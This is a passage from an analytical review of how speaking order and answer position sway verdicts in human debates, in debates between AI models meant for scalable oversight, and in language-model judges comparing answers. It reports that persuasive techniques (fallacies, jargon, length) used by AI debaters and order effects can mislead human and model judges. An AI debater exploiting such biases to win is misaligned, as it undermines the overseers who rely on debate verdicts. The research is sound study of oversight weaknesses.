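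Debating competitions have similar problems. In Public Forum, an American school format, one team of two argues for a proposal (Pro) and another argues against it (Con). Under the National Speech & Debate Association's *Competition Events Guide* (2017), the teams flip a coin before the debate. The winner chooses either a side or a place in the speaking order, and the loser makes the other choice. If the winner chooses Con, for example, the loser may choose to speak second, so Con opens and Pro has the last word.

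The coin gives both teams an equal chance of choosing first, but it doesn't make the debate that follows fair. Under the NSDA's *Public Forum Debate Ballot*, a debate ends with a two-minute summary from each team, three minutes in which all four debaters question one another, and a two-minute "final focus" from each team. Caspar Arbeeny of Case Western Reserve University describes the advantage of giving the second final focus. The team that goes first has to reveal all its closing arguments. The other team can answer them and then win on a separate point, and the first team can't reply.

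The rules forbid new arguments in the final focus, but Arbeeny says that teams often complain about opponents who make them anyway. If the judge doesn't notice that an argument is new, the team that has already finished can do nothing about it. A ban on new arguments therefore restrains the last speaker only if the judge remembers the earlier speeches well enough to enforce it.

Another rule concerns the rebuttals, which the teams give after both have presented their cases. The team that rebuts first has only the opposing case to answer, while the second team has both the opposing case and the opposing rebuttal. *The Other Side of the Coin (Flip)*, an article for debate coaches, argues that judges should require the second team to answer both. Otherwise the second team has as little to answer as the first and still speaks last. The article warns that success could then depend on which team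 wins the coin flip and can "eagerly declare they are second".

A team that wins the coin flip and chooses to speak second gives up the right to choose its side. This shows how much debaters value the last word, but not whether it helps them win. Flip winners' overall results wouldn't measure the effect of speaking last either, because some flip winners choose a side instead.

Questions from the judge can also reduce the effect of speaking last. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), two AI debaters argued about factual claims concerning COVID-19. In each of three rounds, both debaters spoke, and then the human judge could question either of them. A judge who doubted the latest speech could therefore ask the other debater about it, at least until the final round. Over 448 debates, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate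 to 70.1% afterwards. These averages combine debates where the true side spoke first with ones where it spoke second, so they can't show which order helped.

### Results from tournaments and online debates

British Parliamentary debate has two teams on each side. The opening government and opening opposition teams speak first, followed by the closing government and closing opposition teams. A government speaker gives the first speech and a closing opposition speaker gives the last. *Comparing Experienced Judges and Lay Judges* reports results from 20 debates at an elite tournament in 2014. Experienced judges ranked the four teams in each debate, and so did separate panels of people with no background in competitive debating.

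Closing opposition teams tended to do better with both kinds of judge, while opening government teams tended to do worse. The pattern was stronger among the inexperienced judges. The researchers found much the same pattern in seven other years of the tournament and at the 2014 world championship. They concluded that the advantage came from how the positions relate to an audience, not from habits that judges learn in the debating community.

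This fits an advantage for the last word, but speaking late can't be the whole explanation. If it were, closing government would do better than opening opposition, because it speaks later. The researchers instead describe a zigzag across the positions and a bias in favour of opposition teams. Attacking a proposal may be easier than defending one. The tournament can't separate these explanations because the opposition always has the last word.

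The 20 debates are also a small sample of a noisy process. The experienced judges on each panel wrote down their own rankings before discussing the debate, and no panel agreed completely. Evidence from other years makes the pattern more convincing, but there too the effect of side is hard to separate from the effect of speaking order.

Far more data come from debate.org, a website where users debated in writing and other users voted on the winner. Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, studied debates of three to five rounds from a collection of 77,655 debates. They excluded debates that one side forfeited and counted a side as the winner if it led by more than two votes. Con won 63.1% of the three-round debates, 55.1% of the four-round debates and 62.1% of the five-round debates. The researchers thought Con probably won more often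 because it frequently spoke last.

They also report that simply predicting a win for whoever speaks last was right in 67.5% of 6,058 debates. For comparison, two of the researchers read 75 debates and predicted the audience's choice correctly in 77% and 79% of them. The samples differ, but knowing who spoke last seems to be almost as useful for predicting the vote as reading the whole debate.

The rule that the last speaker wins could predict results well even if speaking last had no effect. Suppose Con wins 65% of debates whoever speaks last, perhaps because users tend to propose bold claims that are easy to attack. If Con speaks last in 90% of debates, the rule will be right in 65% of those and in 35% of the debates where Pro speaks last, or 62% overall.

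A better test compares this rule with one that always predicts a win for Con. The two rules differ only when Pro speaks last, so the last-speaker rule can be more accurate overall only if Pro wins most of those debates. The last-speaker rule's accuracy of 67.5% is higher than Con's share of wins at any of the three lengths. If Con won a similar share of the 6,058 debates, then Pro won most of the debates in which it spoke last, and a general preference for Con can't explain that.

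Even then, the last word might not be the cause, because users could choose which debates to enter. People who accept a challenge can pick one they expect to win. If they also tend to speak last, the last speaker will win more often even if order has no effect. To isolate the effect of speaking order, an experimenter would have to randomly assign both the sides and the order.

Audience votes also reflect what people believed before the debate. In *Winning a Debate*, O'Connell analysed 88 debates from Intelligence Squared, a series that polls its audience before and after each event. The side with more support at the end had usually started with more. If debate.org voters tended to disagree with the claims under debate, Con would have an advantage unrelated to the arguments or their order.

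Intelligence Squared tries to correct for this by declaring the side that gains more support the winner. But an already popular side has fewer people left to persuade. In seven of the debates, the side defending the proposal began with at least 60% support, and it lost six of them under this rule. Debates with a known correct answer avoid the problem of deciding which side argued better, although prior opinions can still influence the judges.

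### An experiment with detective stories

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, ran such an experiment at Brown University. They had language models debate who was guilty in four short detective stories with known solutions. One model accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had found most suspicious. The human judges saw only the debate.

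Each debate had six turns. In the first two, the debaters described the case, each emphasizing facts that favoured their side. They made their accusations in the next two and their rebuttals in the last two. The same side opened all three stages, so its opponent always had the last word.

The main purpose was to test four persuasive techniques: returning repeatedly to one early fact, using logical fallacies, adding professional-sounding jargon and arguing at greater length. For each story, the researchers produced one debate without these techniques and two versions of each technique for each side, which made 17 debates per story and 68 in total.

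The researchers recruited 400 people and excluded 29 for reading implausibly fast and two for failing a question about the story. Each of the remaining 369 judged one debate. They had to read the turns in sequence and received a 50-cent bonus if they chose the correct side. The persuasive techniques moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average.

Speaking order was associated with a larger difference. Participants chose correctly 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the 72 judgments of debates without persuasive techniques, the figures were 75% and 32%. The side that spoke first won 61% of all verdicts and 71% of those on debates without persuasive techniques.

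The design gave the opening side a good chance to frame the case. Participants knew nothing about the case until that side described it, and they read only about 600 to 830 words before giving a single verdict. Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model predicts primacy under these conditions. The result also resembles Pyszczynski and Wrightsman's finding that mock jurors tended to favour the first side to give a full account.

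However, the last word was weaker here than in a normal debate. The models were told to make their accusations independently, and for the rebuttals they received a fixed summary of the opposing accusation instead of the opponent's actual words. The closing speaker therefore couldn't exploit a mistake in the previous speech or answer the other side's rebuttal point by point. If the opening side had an advantage in this experiment, we could learn from it about the effect of reading one account first, but little about the value of a live reply.

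### Separating speaking order from the story

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had the side accusing the culprit speak first in two of the four stories and second in the other two. They write that this balance lets them estimate the effect of position without confounding. But the order never changed within a story, so comparing the two orders also means comparing different stories.

The appendix makes it possible to compare the stories. The participants' accuracy figures in the table seem to cover only the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analysed. The readers' figures come from a website where people read the full stories and voted on whether each suspect was guilty or innocent. The last column shows how many of six language models chose the culprit after reading the unmanipulated debate.

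| Story | When the culprit's accuser spoke | Participants who were correct | Readers who voted the culprit guilty | Readers who voted the rival guilty | Models that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | first | 72% | 82% | 34% | 3 of 6 |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | first | 66% | 58% | 55% | 2 of 6 |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | second | 51% | 88% | 25% | 5 of 6 |
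| *The Missing Briefcase* | second | 29% | 66% | 48% | 3 of 6 |

Participants did better on the two stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke first than on the other two. Even if order had no effect, this would happen by chance one time in six, because there are six ways to choose two stories out of four. The researchers report a probability below one in a thousand for a difference this large to arise by chance, but their calculation treats the 369 verdicts as independent evidence about order and doesn't account for having only four stories.

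The story affected accuracy even when the speaking order stayed the same. The culprit's accuser spoke second in both *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* and *The Missing Briefcase*, yet accuracy differed by 22 points between them, as large as the overall difference between the two speaking orders.

The participants' explanations suggest that some debates may have been easier because they included a more useful clue. In *The Diamond Necklace*, the culprit wore pointed heels that left marks in the carpet, while the innocent suspect had coat pockets large enough to hide the necklace. Of the 34 people who based their decision on physical evidence such as the heel marks, 29 were correct, compared with 4 of the other 16. In the two harder stories, where the culprit's accuser spoke second, only three people in total relied on physical evidence.

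There is also evidence against this explanation. Readers of the full stories didn't find the culprit easier to identify in the two stories where the accuser later spoke first. They were almost evenly divided between the culprit and the rival in *The Diamond Necklace*, and they found the culprit much more suspicious in *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy*. If these differences had carried over to the debates, they would have reduced the observed advantage for the opening side.

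But the debates used only some facts from each story, so a mystery that was easy to solve from the full text could become difficult in the debate. The language models did judge the debates themselves, and were correct in 5 of 12 judgments when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 8 of 12 when it spoke second. This also gives no sign that the first two debates were easier. But the models' verdicts may also depend on speaking order. If they tended to favour the last speaker, they would find the culprit more often when the accuser spoke second, even if those debates were no easier.

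The results for the persuasive techniques don't separate the effect of speaking order from the strength of the case either. Participants chose the side using a technique 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% of the time when it spoke second. Each story had debates where the first speaker used the technique and debates where the second speaker did, but the first speaker in a given story always accused the same suspect. The difference could therefore come from speaking first, or from the first speaker having the stronger case in some of the stories.

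An advantage for the opening side is therefore plausible, but the study can't show how much of the 22-point difference comes from speaking order. A new experiment could use the same four stories and randomly assign participants to debates in which one side or the other speaks first. Comparing the two orders within each story would remove the differences in difficulty. Because the original speeches hardly respond to each other, the researchers could keep the wording and swap the speakers' turns within each stage. To measure the value of a live reply as well, they would have to generate new debates in which each model reads what its opponent has said.

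## Speaking order when language models judge or argue debates

With language models, researchers can easily run the same debate many times, with either side opening and the same judge reading every version. Both sides can also easily speak at once, because each debater only has to produce a text. Two large experiments from 2024 on debate as a way of supervising AI had both sides speak at once by default.

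### Simultaneous and sequential turns

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compares sequential turns with the simultaneous turns that Irving and colleagues suggested. In sequential turns, Alice speaks first in each round, and Bob reads her speech before writing his.

Over three sequential rounds, Bob can answer all three of Alice's speeches, while Alice can answer only his first two. With simultaneous turns, each debater can answer only the other's first two speeches, so both get an unanswered final speech. Replies also come a round later than in a sequential debate, and a debate with only one simultaneous round has no replies.

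Both formats still have a display order. In Kenton and colleagues' transcripts, Alice's speech always appears above Bob's, whichever format the debaters used. The transcripts in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) always show Debater A first. Debater A also argues for answer A, which the question to the judge lists first.

Simultaneous turns make it easier to test for position bias. Neither speech in a round replies to the other, so an experimenter can swap their order on the page without putting a reply before the speech it answers. Khan and colleagues also kept the letters A and B out of the debaters' instructions, because a speech that mentioned "answer A" would be wrong after the swap. In the versions where a human judge could ask questions, the debaters needed names, so they ran a separate debate for each position.

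The format also affects which speeches the debaters give. In Khan and colleagues' strongest setting, a debater wrote 16 candidate speeches for each turn, and another model picked the most persuasive. The opponent's speech for that round didn't exist yet, so that model was given the placeholder "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." This favours speeches that are persuasive on their own. In a sequential debate, the model could instead pick the speech that best answers what the opponent has just said.

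### The concluding side in online debates

Debates on debate.org are sequential, so one side always has the last word. In 2024, Liu and colleagues analysed the audience's votes on these debates and tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges. On 1,500 debates, when each model was given the labels that suited it best, GPT-3.5 agreed with the audience about 82% of the time and GPT-4 about 86%.

To look for bias, the researchers built a balanced set of 1,300 debates. Pro opened half of them and Con the other half, and each side won half of the debates it opened. A judge that always chose the side that spoke last would therefore agree with the audience exactly half the time. The prompt contained the whole debate, with a label before each speech, followed by a question that named the two labels as possible answers, so the researchers could separately test the effects of option order, label wording and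 speaking last.

All three affected GPT-3.5. With every pair of labels, it chose Con more often when the question named Con second rather than first. It also preferred the label B to A, and −1 to 1, but showed no significant preference between P and C. To test the effect of speaking last, the researchers compared debates that Pro concluded with debates that Con concluded, always naming Pro first in the question.

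| Labels for Pro and Con | Pro chosen when Pro concluded | Pro chosen when Con concluded | Log-odds added by concluding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 389 of 642 (61%) | 215 of 642 (33%) | 0.56 |
| P and C | 408 of 653 (62%) | 184 of 644 (29%) | 0.71 |
| 1 and −1 | 238 of 647 (37%) | 70 of 645 (11%) | 0.78 |
| Pro and Con | 399 of 617 (65%) | 248 of 674 (37%) | 0.57 |

The last column is half the difference between the log-odds of the two percentages, the same calculation that gives g from two accuracies. The counts differ slightly from the 650 debates of each kind in the design, but not enough to change the pattern.

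When the sides were labeled 1 and −1, GPT-3.5 favored −1 so strongly that it usually chose Con even when Pro spoke last. Speaking last raised Pro's share by only 26 percentage points, the smallest change in the table, but it raised Pro's log-odds the most. The log-odds are useful because a judge's strong preference for a label can make the effect of speaking order look smaller in percentage points than it is.

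GPT-4 also tended to favour the concluding side. Liu and colleagues suggest that language models give extra weight to the final arguments, which would be a recency effect. But the concluding side may instead have had better arguments, since balancing the audience's votes doesn't balance argument quality.

Suppose the concluding side argues better in 70% of debates, perhaps because it can answer everything the other side has said, and the audience picks the better side 80% of the time. The concluding side then wins 62% of the votes. It argued better in 90% of the debates it won and 37% of those it lost. In a sample with equal numbers of wins and losses, it therefore argued better in 64% of the debates. A perfect judge would choose it 64% of the time, as often as GPT-3.5 did with the labels A and B.

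GPT-3.5's preference could therefore come from recency bias, a real advantage in replying, or both. Several careful readers could rate the same debates to give a more accurate measure than the audience's judgments. If they rated the sides equally and the model still preferred the last speaker, recency bias would be the more likely explanation.

Some of GPT-3.5's other behaviour also gives reason for caution. When Liu and colleagues asked it to name the loser instead of the winner, its accuracy fell from 82% to 38%, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4 scored 81% on the same task. Both models are now several generations old, and Liu and colleagues warned that these biases might disappear in later versions.

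### Position bias without a speaking order

In Khan and colleagues' experiments, debaters argued about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. Each debater defended one of two answers to a question about the story and could quote passages, which a program checked against the text. After three rounds of debate between copies of GPT-4-Turbo, the best model judges chose the correct answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%. Without any help, they were right 48% and 60% of the time.

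The model judges read every debate twice, once in each display order. Their accuracy depended on whether the correct answer came first or second, and GPT-3.5-Turbo showed the largest difference. GPT-4-Base, which lacks the later training that turns a model into an assistant, always chose A when the researchers tried it. The swap moved the speeches, the labels and the listed answers together, so the results don't show which of these affected the judges. The difference in accuracy can't come from an advantage in replying, because the speeches were the same in both orders and neither side had seen the other's current speech.

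The evidence on people is less clear. Khan and colleagues say in one part of their paper that human judges have "minimal" position bias, and in another that they have about as much as GPT-4-Turbo. Both statements could be accurate if GPT-4-Turbo's own bias was small. The comparison used only 47 questions, and the human judges read a separately generated debate for each position, so some of the difference between positions could come from better speeches in one of the debates.

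Position affected people's accuracy more when they answered without a debate. This could happen even if their preference for one position was no stronger, because the same preference changes accuracy more when the judge has less evidence about which answer is correct.

Khan and colleagues expected GPT-4-Turbo to be close to 50% confident in its answer when swapping the order changed its verdict. Its average confidence was lower in these cases, which suggests that many of the reversals were close calls. But they report that in 25% of cases, presumably of the reversals, the model was more than 98% confident despite changing its answer. Low confidence therefore doesn't identify all the verdicts that depend on order.

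### Comparing the two formats

Kenton and colleagues compared debates with sequential and simultaneous turns. Their main experiments covered nine tasks with 128 questions each, including reading comprehension, mathematics, logic and questions about images. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and the judges ranged from the much smaller Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. The researchers thought that speaking last might give a debater an advantage in sequential debates, but they found no significant difference between the formats and concluded that the asymmetry was unimportant.

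That conclusion is reasonable if the goal is to choose a format that gives accurate verdicts. But accuracy is much less informative about whether speaking last helps a debater win. Bob defended the correct answer in about half the debates, so any advantage he gained would have made a correct verdict more likely in those debates and less likely in the rest, and overall accuracy averages over both.

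A hypothetical judge has a correctness strength of 1 and a position strength of 0.5 in favour of the speech printed first, which is Alice's. With simultaneous turns, the judge is right 82% of the time when Alice has the correct answer and 62% when Bob does, or 72% on average, and Bob wins 40% of the debates. If sequential turns give Bob an advantage of 0.5 for having the last word, this cancels the judge's preference for Alice's position. The judge is then right 73% of the time whoever has the correct answer, and Bob wins half the debates.

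| | Simultaneous turns | Sequential turns |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when Alice is correct | 82% | 73% |
| Accuracy when Bob is correct | 62% | 73% |
| Average accuracy | 72% | 73% |
| Debates won by Bob | 40% | 50% |

In this example, having the last word raises Bob's share of wins by 10 points but average accuracy by only 1 point. Even with all 1,152 questions, a single measurement of accuracy near 73% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the experiment could easily miss a 1-point difference. Comparing how often Bob wins in each format would be a much more sensitive test.

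The last word may also have had little value in these debates. Kenton and colleagues found that cutting the debate from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy. With simultaneous turns, a single round contains no replies, so the judges seem to have done about as well without replies as with them. If two rounds of replies added little, one extra reply for Bob probably added little too. Kenton and colleagues note that debaters trained to win might learn to use the later rounds to attack their opponent's claims. The last word could then become more valuable.

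The three studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Liu and colleagues measured how often the last speaker won, using debates of six to ten speeches written by people. Khan and colleagues measured how accuracy changed when the same short speeches swapped positions, so their result reflects display order and labels. Kenton and colleagues measured average accuracy under different speaking rules. They also observed that judges often preferred one position, and more strongly in debates than when the judge answered alone or questioned a single adviser. The same judge could prefer the last speaker in long debates, prefer one position on the page, and have the same average accuracy under different speaking rules.

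### Models that debate towards a joint answer

Researchers also use debate to help a group of models solve a problem together. The models don't have to defend assigned answers and can switch to different ones. There is often no separate judge, and the group's answer is usually the one most of the models give at the end.

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, tested speaking order in groups of one stronger language model and two copies of a weaker one. They used ten combinations of models, such as GPT-4o-mini with Gemini 3 Flash, and 798 multiple-choice questions on science, mathematics and other academic subjects. The models spoke one after another for four rounds, each reading everything written so far, and the majority of their final answers became the group's answer. The researchers compared results when the stronger model spoke first in every round with results when it spoke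 last.

To measure influence, the researchers first asked each model to answer alone. They then looked at questions on which the stronger and weaker models disagreed and the group chose one of their two answers. These made up about 45% of all questions. When the stronger model spoke first, the group chose its answer in 79.8% of these cases, compared with 58.8% when the stronger model spoke last.

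Accuracy changed much less, from 66.4% with the stronger model last to 68.8% with it first. A change of 21 points on 45% of the questions affects only about 9% of all questions. Adopting the stronger model's answer also didn't always help, because sometimes only the weaker model was right and sometimes both were wrong. The stronger model scored 62.3% alone and the weaker one 41.3%. Given that gap, accuracy would have risen by around 4 points if the affected questions had been typical disagreements. It rose by only about 2 points, so the stronger model was probably less reliable than usual on the questions where order mattered.

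Adding two weaker models gave better results than the stronger model working alone, even in the worse speaking order. The gain was larger when the weaker models spoke later.

Xu and colleagues call this a first-speaker bias. One likely reason is that only the first model answers without seeing another model's answer. If the stronger model speaks last and the first two speakers persuade it, it may never mention the answer it would have given alone, so the other models can't consider it.

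An experiment with the models' instructions supports this explanation. When the stronger model spoke last but was told to be less agreeable, its influence rose by 9.6 points and the group's accuracy by 1.6. This recovered nearly half of the influence and about 70% of the accuracy lost by having it speak last. Telling it to be more agreeable reduced accuracy by 5.1 points. When the researchers made the stronger model less agreeable and the weaker models more agreeable, the stronger model gained still more influence, but the group's accuracy fell slightly, from 68.1% to 67.2%, apparently because the weaker models stopped defending some correct answers.

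The design doesn't separate the effect of speaking first from the effect of being outnumbered. When the stronger model speaks third, it has already read speeches from two copies of the weaker model, the second of which had read the first one's answer, so it may be responding to an apparent majority. When the stronger model speaks first, the next model has read only one opposing answer. A debate between one strong and one weak model would remove this problem, although the group would then need another way to settle ties.

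Under these rules, the final speaker also has little influence, because nobody speaks after it in round four and the only vote it can still change is its own. In an ordinary debate, the judge decides after hearing the last speech. The debaters must also keep defending their assigned answers, so the opening speaker can't win by persuading the opponent. The 21-point difference in influence is therefore not good evidence of who would win a judged debate.

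The order effect was smaller when the stronger model had a larger lead over the weaker ones. Each additional point of difference in their accuracy when answering alone reduced the influence penalty for speaking last by about 0.4 points. Xu and colleagues found no similar change in the accuracy penalty.

### When later answers weigh more

An earlier study, *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), found an advantage for later positions. Ten copies of a model answered each question independently, then each copy read the others' answers and wrote a new one. The researchers changed only where the answers appeared in the text the copies read.

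Placing the correct answers last often made the group more accurate. With the small model Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy on logic puzzles rose from 41.2% in the usual order to 64.0%. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model went from 65.2% to 89.6% on questions about geometric shapes. Some more capable models gained less. GPT-4o-mini rose from 87.2% to 90.4% on the logic puzzles, and Qwen-plus stayed at 94.0%. This is only partly because accurate models have less room to improve, since GPT-4o-mini also gained less in log-odds (about 0.3, compared with 0.9 for Qwen2.5-3B).

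This method requires knowing the correct answer in advance, so it can't be used to solve new problems. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried placing the most common answer last, which helped in most of their tests, but by less. Qwen2.5-3B reached 50.0% on the logic puzzles, while taking a vote among independent answers gave 54.0%.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether later positions also helped wrong answers. They chose three questions and collected 40 correct and 40 incorrect responses to each. They gave the model one group of 40 first, then gradually added responses from the other. The outcome tended to favour whichever group came later, even when it was wrong. They report that 20 opposing responses after the first 40 were enough to produce "a 50% change". Three questions are too few to show how widely this number applies, but later positions also had an advantage in their larger experiments.

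Xu and colleagues point out that the two studies changed different things. Zhang and colleagues changed the display order of finished answers. No model could influence another's first answer, so moving an answer to the end affected only how the models read it. In the Singapore experiment, speaking earlier changed what the other models wrote.

Suppose that, working alone, one model would answer X and two others would answer Y. If they write independently and their answers appear in the order X, Y, Y, a reader who gives more weight to later texts will lean towards Y. Now suppose they speak in turn, starting with the model that prefers X. If it persuades the second model, and the two together persuade the third, all three will answer X. The same reader will now choose X, because the later texts, which the reader still weights more heavily, repeat the first speaker's answer.

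A recency effect in reading can therefore coexist with an advantage for speaking first, and can even strengthen it. If this explanation is right, the first speaker should lose much of its advantage when every model in a sequential debate has to write down its own answer before reading the others and all of these answers stay in the record, but neither experiment tested this.

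## Language-model judges' preference for the first or second answer

Soon after researchers began using chatbots to judge pairs of answers, they noticed that the chatbots often favoured the answer in one position. Studies from 2025 and 2026 still find this bias in many models, but its size and direction vary between tests.

### The first measurements in 2023

*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed that the order of answers could decide which of two chatbots was judged better. The researchers had ChatGPT compare its own answers to 80 questions with those of Vicuna-13B, a small open model. By choosing the order, they could make Vicuna win on 66 of the questions.

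Zheng and colleagues measured consistency, the share of pairs on which a judge gives the same verdict in both orders. On pairs of very similar answers, consistency was 65.0% for GPT-4, 46.2% for GPT-3.5 and 23.8% for Claude-v1.

All these judges are now obsolete. Norman and colleagues put the flip rates in earlier research at 25% to 50%, compared with 9% for their own median judge on MT-Bench. Better models and easier pairs probably each account for some of the difference.

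### First-choice shares of 21 judges

The 2026 comparison by Norman and colleagues covers the most judges, with 21 models from nine companies. All judged MT-Bench pairs with the same instructions. Each judge's position-bias score measures how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half.

Four of the 21 judges were within 0.01 of one half: Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.002), Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 (both 0.004) and Claude Sonnet 4 (0.008). Thirteen were within 0.05. DeepSeek V3.2 (0.094), Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.125) and Qwen 3 8B (0.192) were farthest from one half.

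Norman and colleagues conclude that reasoning and frontier models have less position bias than small, cheap ones. The ten models they class as frontier or open-source systems of April 2026 have an average bias of 0.036, compared with 0.062 for the eleven older and cheaper models. But much of that gap comes from two of the eleven, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other nine average 0.040.

Before testing the newest models, the researchers predicted that three with built-in reasoning would all score below 0.05 for position bias. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038. GPT-5.4, which scored 0.083, and DeepSeek V3.2 were among the four most biased judges. The researchers had switched off reasoning in these three models and four others to keep the comparison fair, so the scores don't show how they judge when they reason first.

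The position-bias scores may also reflect something other than order. If every verdict names a winner, order can move the share of verdicts for the first answer away from one half by at most half the flip rate. Llama 3.3 70B flipped on 7.7% of MT-Bench pairs, which limits the effect of order to 0.039, but its position-bias score is 0.057. GLM-5's score of 0.052 also exceeds its limit of 0.048, based on a flip rate of 9.6%.

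Ties could explain this. Suppose a judge with no position bias declares a tie in 10% of its verdicts, and the calculation counts each tie as a verdict that the first answer didn't win. The first answer then wins 45% of verdicts, and the judge gets a score of 0.05. The two measurements may also have used different pairs or runs. In either case, small differences between judges in the middle of the list mean little.

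### A strong preference for the second summary

Unlike the 21-judge comparison, *BayesJudge* reports the direction of the bias. Its three judges compared summaries of news articles at temperature zero and were told to reply with only A, B, or C (for a tie).

The paper's percentages are shares of the order-sensitive pairs, in which one position won both times, rather than of all pairs. It reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second summary in 99.87% of its order-sensitive pairs (794 of 795). The corresponding figure for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 64%, comes from only 106 pairs.

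The study's main experiments used 1,000 pairs. If this one did too, the judges compare as follows:

| Judge | Verdict depended on order | Second summary won both times | First summary won both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91% | 79% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 27% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14% | 7% | 4% |

The study also fits a model with a position term, β, for each judge. Like the position strength g, β describes how being placed first changes an answer's log-odds against the other answer, with g = 2β. The published estimates correspond to a g of about −4.7 for Haiku, −1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.2 for DeepSeek. If two summaries were equally good and the judge had to choose, Haiku would pick the second about 99% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 76% and DeepSeek 55%.

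The method may understate strong biases. In a simulation with a judge whose true β was 2.0, it arrived at an estimate of 1.4.

DeepSeek's estimate is consistent with no bias, and the paper calls the model "effectively position-invariant". But the raw counts, 68 pairs for the second summary and 38 for the first, suggest a slight lean. If each of these pairs were an independent fair coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur in only about one in 200 experiments. Even so, the net effect is about 3% of all pairs.

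According to the paper, combining judges with different biases lets the biases cancel out. The biases of these three judges could not cancel out, because all three leaned towards the second summary. Averaging their verdicts would reduce Haiku's bias but not remove it.

### Flip rates on easy and difficult pairs

Feng and colleagues measured how often 13 judges failed to exactly reverse their verdict when two answers swapped places. They collected 650 questions and produced two sets of six answers to each. The answers in the easy set came from models of very different ability, while those in the hard set all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each judge compared all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders, giving 19,500 verdicts per set.

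| Judge | Inconsistent on easy pairs | Inconsistent on hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% | 41.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% |

According to the paper's abstract, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. The table supports this figure for Gemini but shows a much higher rate for GPT-5-Chat.

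In the separate test of three small models, Qwen3-4B was inconsistent on 44.4% of the pairs, but the same version was inconsistent less often on both of the larger sets. With 1,120 pairs, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about three points, so the pairs or the settings must have differed. The smaller test's rates are therefore a poor guide to how these models usually behave.

Results on the hard set can be roughly compared with those of Zheng and colleagues in 2023, because they also used pairs of answers from a single model. GPT-4 was consistent on 65% of their pairs. On the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Pro was consistent on 75% and GPT-5-Chat on 56%. The questions and answers differ, so these results don't show that GPT-5-Chat is a worse judge than GPT-4 was. But they are little evidence that newer models have solved the problem when answers are close in quality.

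All the judges ran at their default temperature, so an unknown part of the 25% or 44% is random inconsistency rather than an effect of order.

### An unclear result about first place

Yagubyan reports a preference for the first answer. In 50 runs on each of the 29 questions, GPT-4o-mini gave most of its verdicts to answer A on 21 questions (72%), and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 (59%). These are percentages of questions, not verdicts, so they don't measure how often each model chose the first answer.

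A more serious problem is that the meaning of "A" is unclear. Yagubyan interprets it as the answer shown first, but also writes that GPT-4o-mini wrote response A and GPT-4o wrote response B, and that their order on the page varied at random between runs. If "A" in the tallies means GPT-4o-mini's response, wherever it appeared, the 72% shows only that GPT-4o-mini often preferred its own answers. Yagubyan acknowledges that such self-preference could explain part of the result.

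The study also finds significant position bias on 24 of the 29 questions for both judges. Significance required at least 33 of the 50 verdicts on a question to favor the same answer. In the published tallies for GPT-4o-mini, exactly 24 questions had a majority that large. The test therefore seems to detect lopsided verdicts whatever their cause, so a judge that always picked the better answer, regardless of its position, would show "position bias" on all 29 questions.

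If the tallies follow position instead, the result would be alarming, because GPT-4o-mini gave all 50 verdicts on several questions to the same letter. It would have chosen the same position every time, even as the answers switched places. The raw records could settle this if they show each answer's position in each run. Until someone checks them, the study is weak evidence for a preference for the first position.

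### Why the direction differs between models and tasks

Even the earliest studies differed on which position the judges favoured. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to favour the second answer. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, favoured the first answer in 50.0% of cases and the second in only 1.2%. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues asked for a score for each answer, while Zheng and colleagues asked which answer was better.

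More recent results vary just as much in strength. On news summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first answer in roughly 10% of its verdicts, which is about 0.4 from an even split. Norman and colleagues report a distance of only 0.041 for the same model on MT-Bench. The tests used different kinds of text and differently worded instructions, and *BayesJudge* allowed only a one-letter reply. Any of these differences could contribute to the gap, but neither study varied them one at a time for this model.

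Labels can also change which position a judge prefers. The summaries were labeled "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", and these labels stayed with the positions when the answers swapped places, so Haiku may have preferred the letter B, the second position, or both.

Suppose being first adds 0.5 to an answer's log-odds of being chosen, and being labelled B adds 0.8. If the second answer is labelled B, it has a net advantage of 0.3, and the judge appears to favour second place. If the experimenter then replaces only the letters, using labels the judge has no preference between, the 0.5 for being first remains and the judge appears to favour first place.

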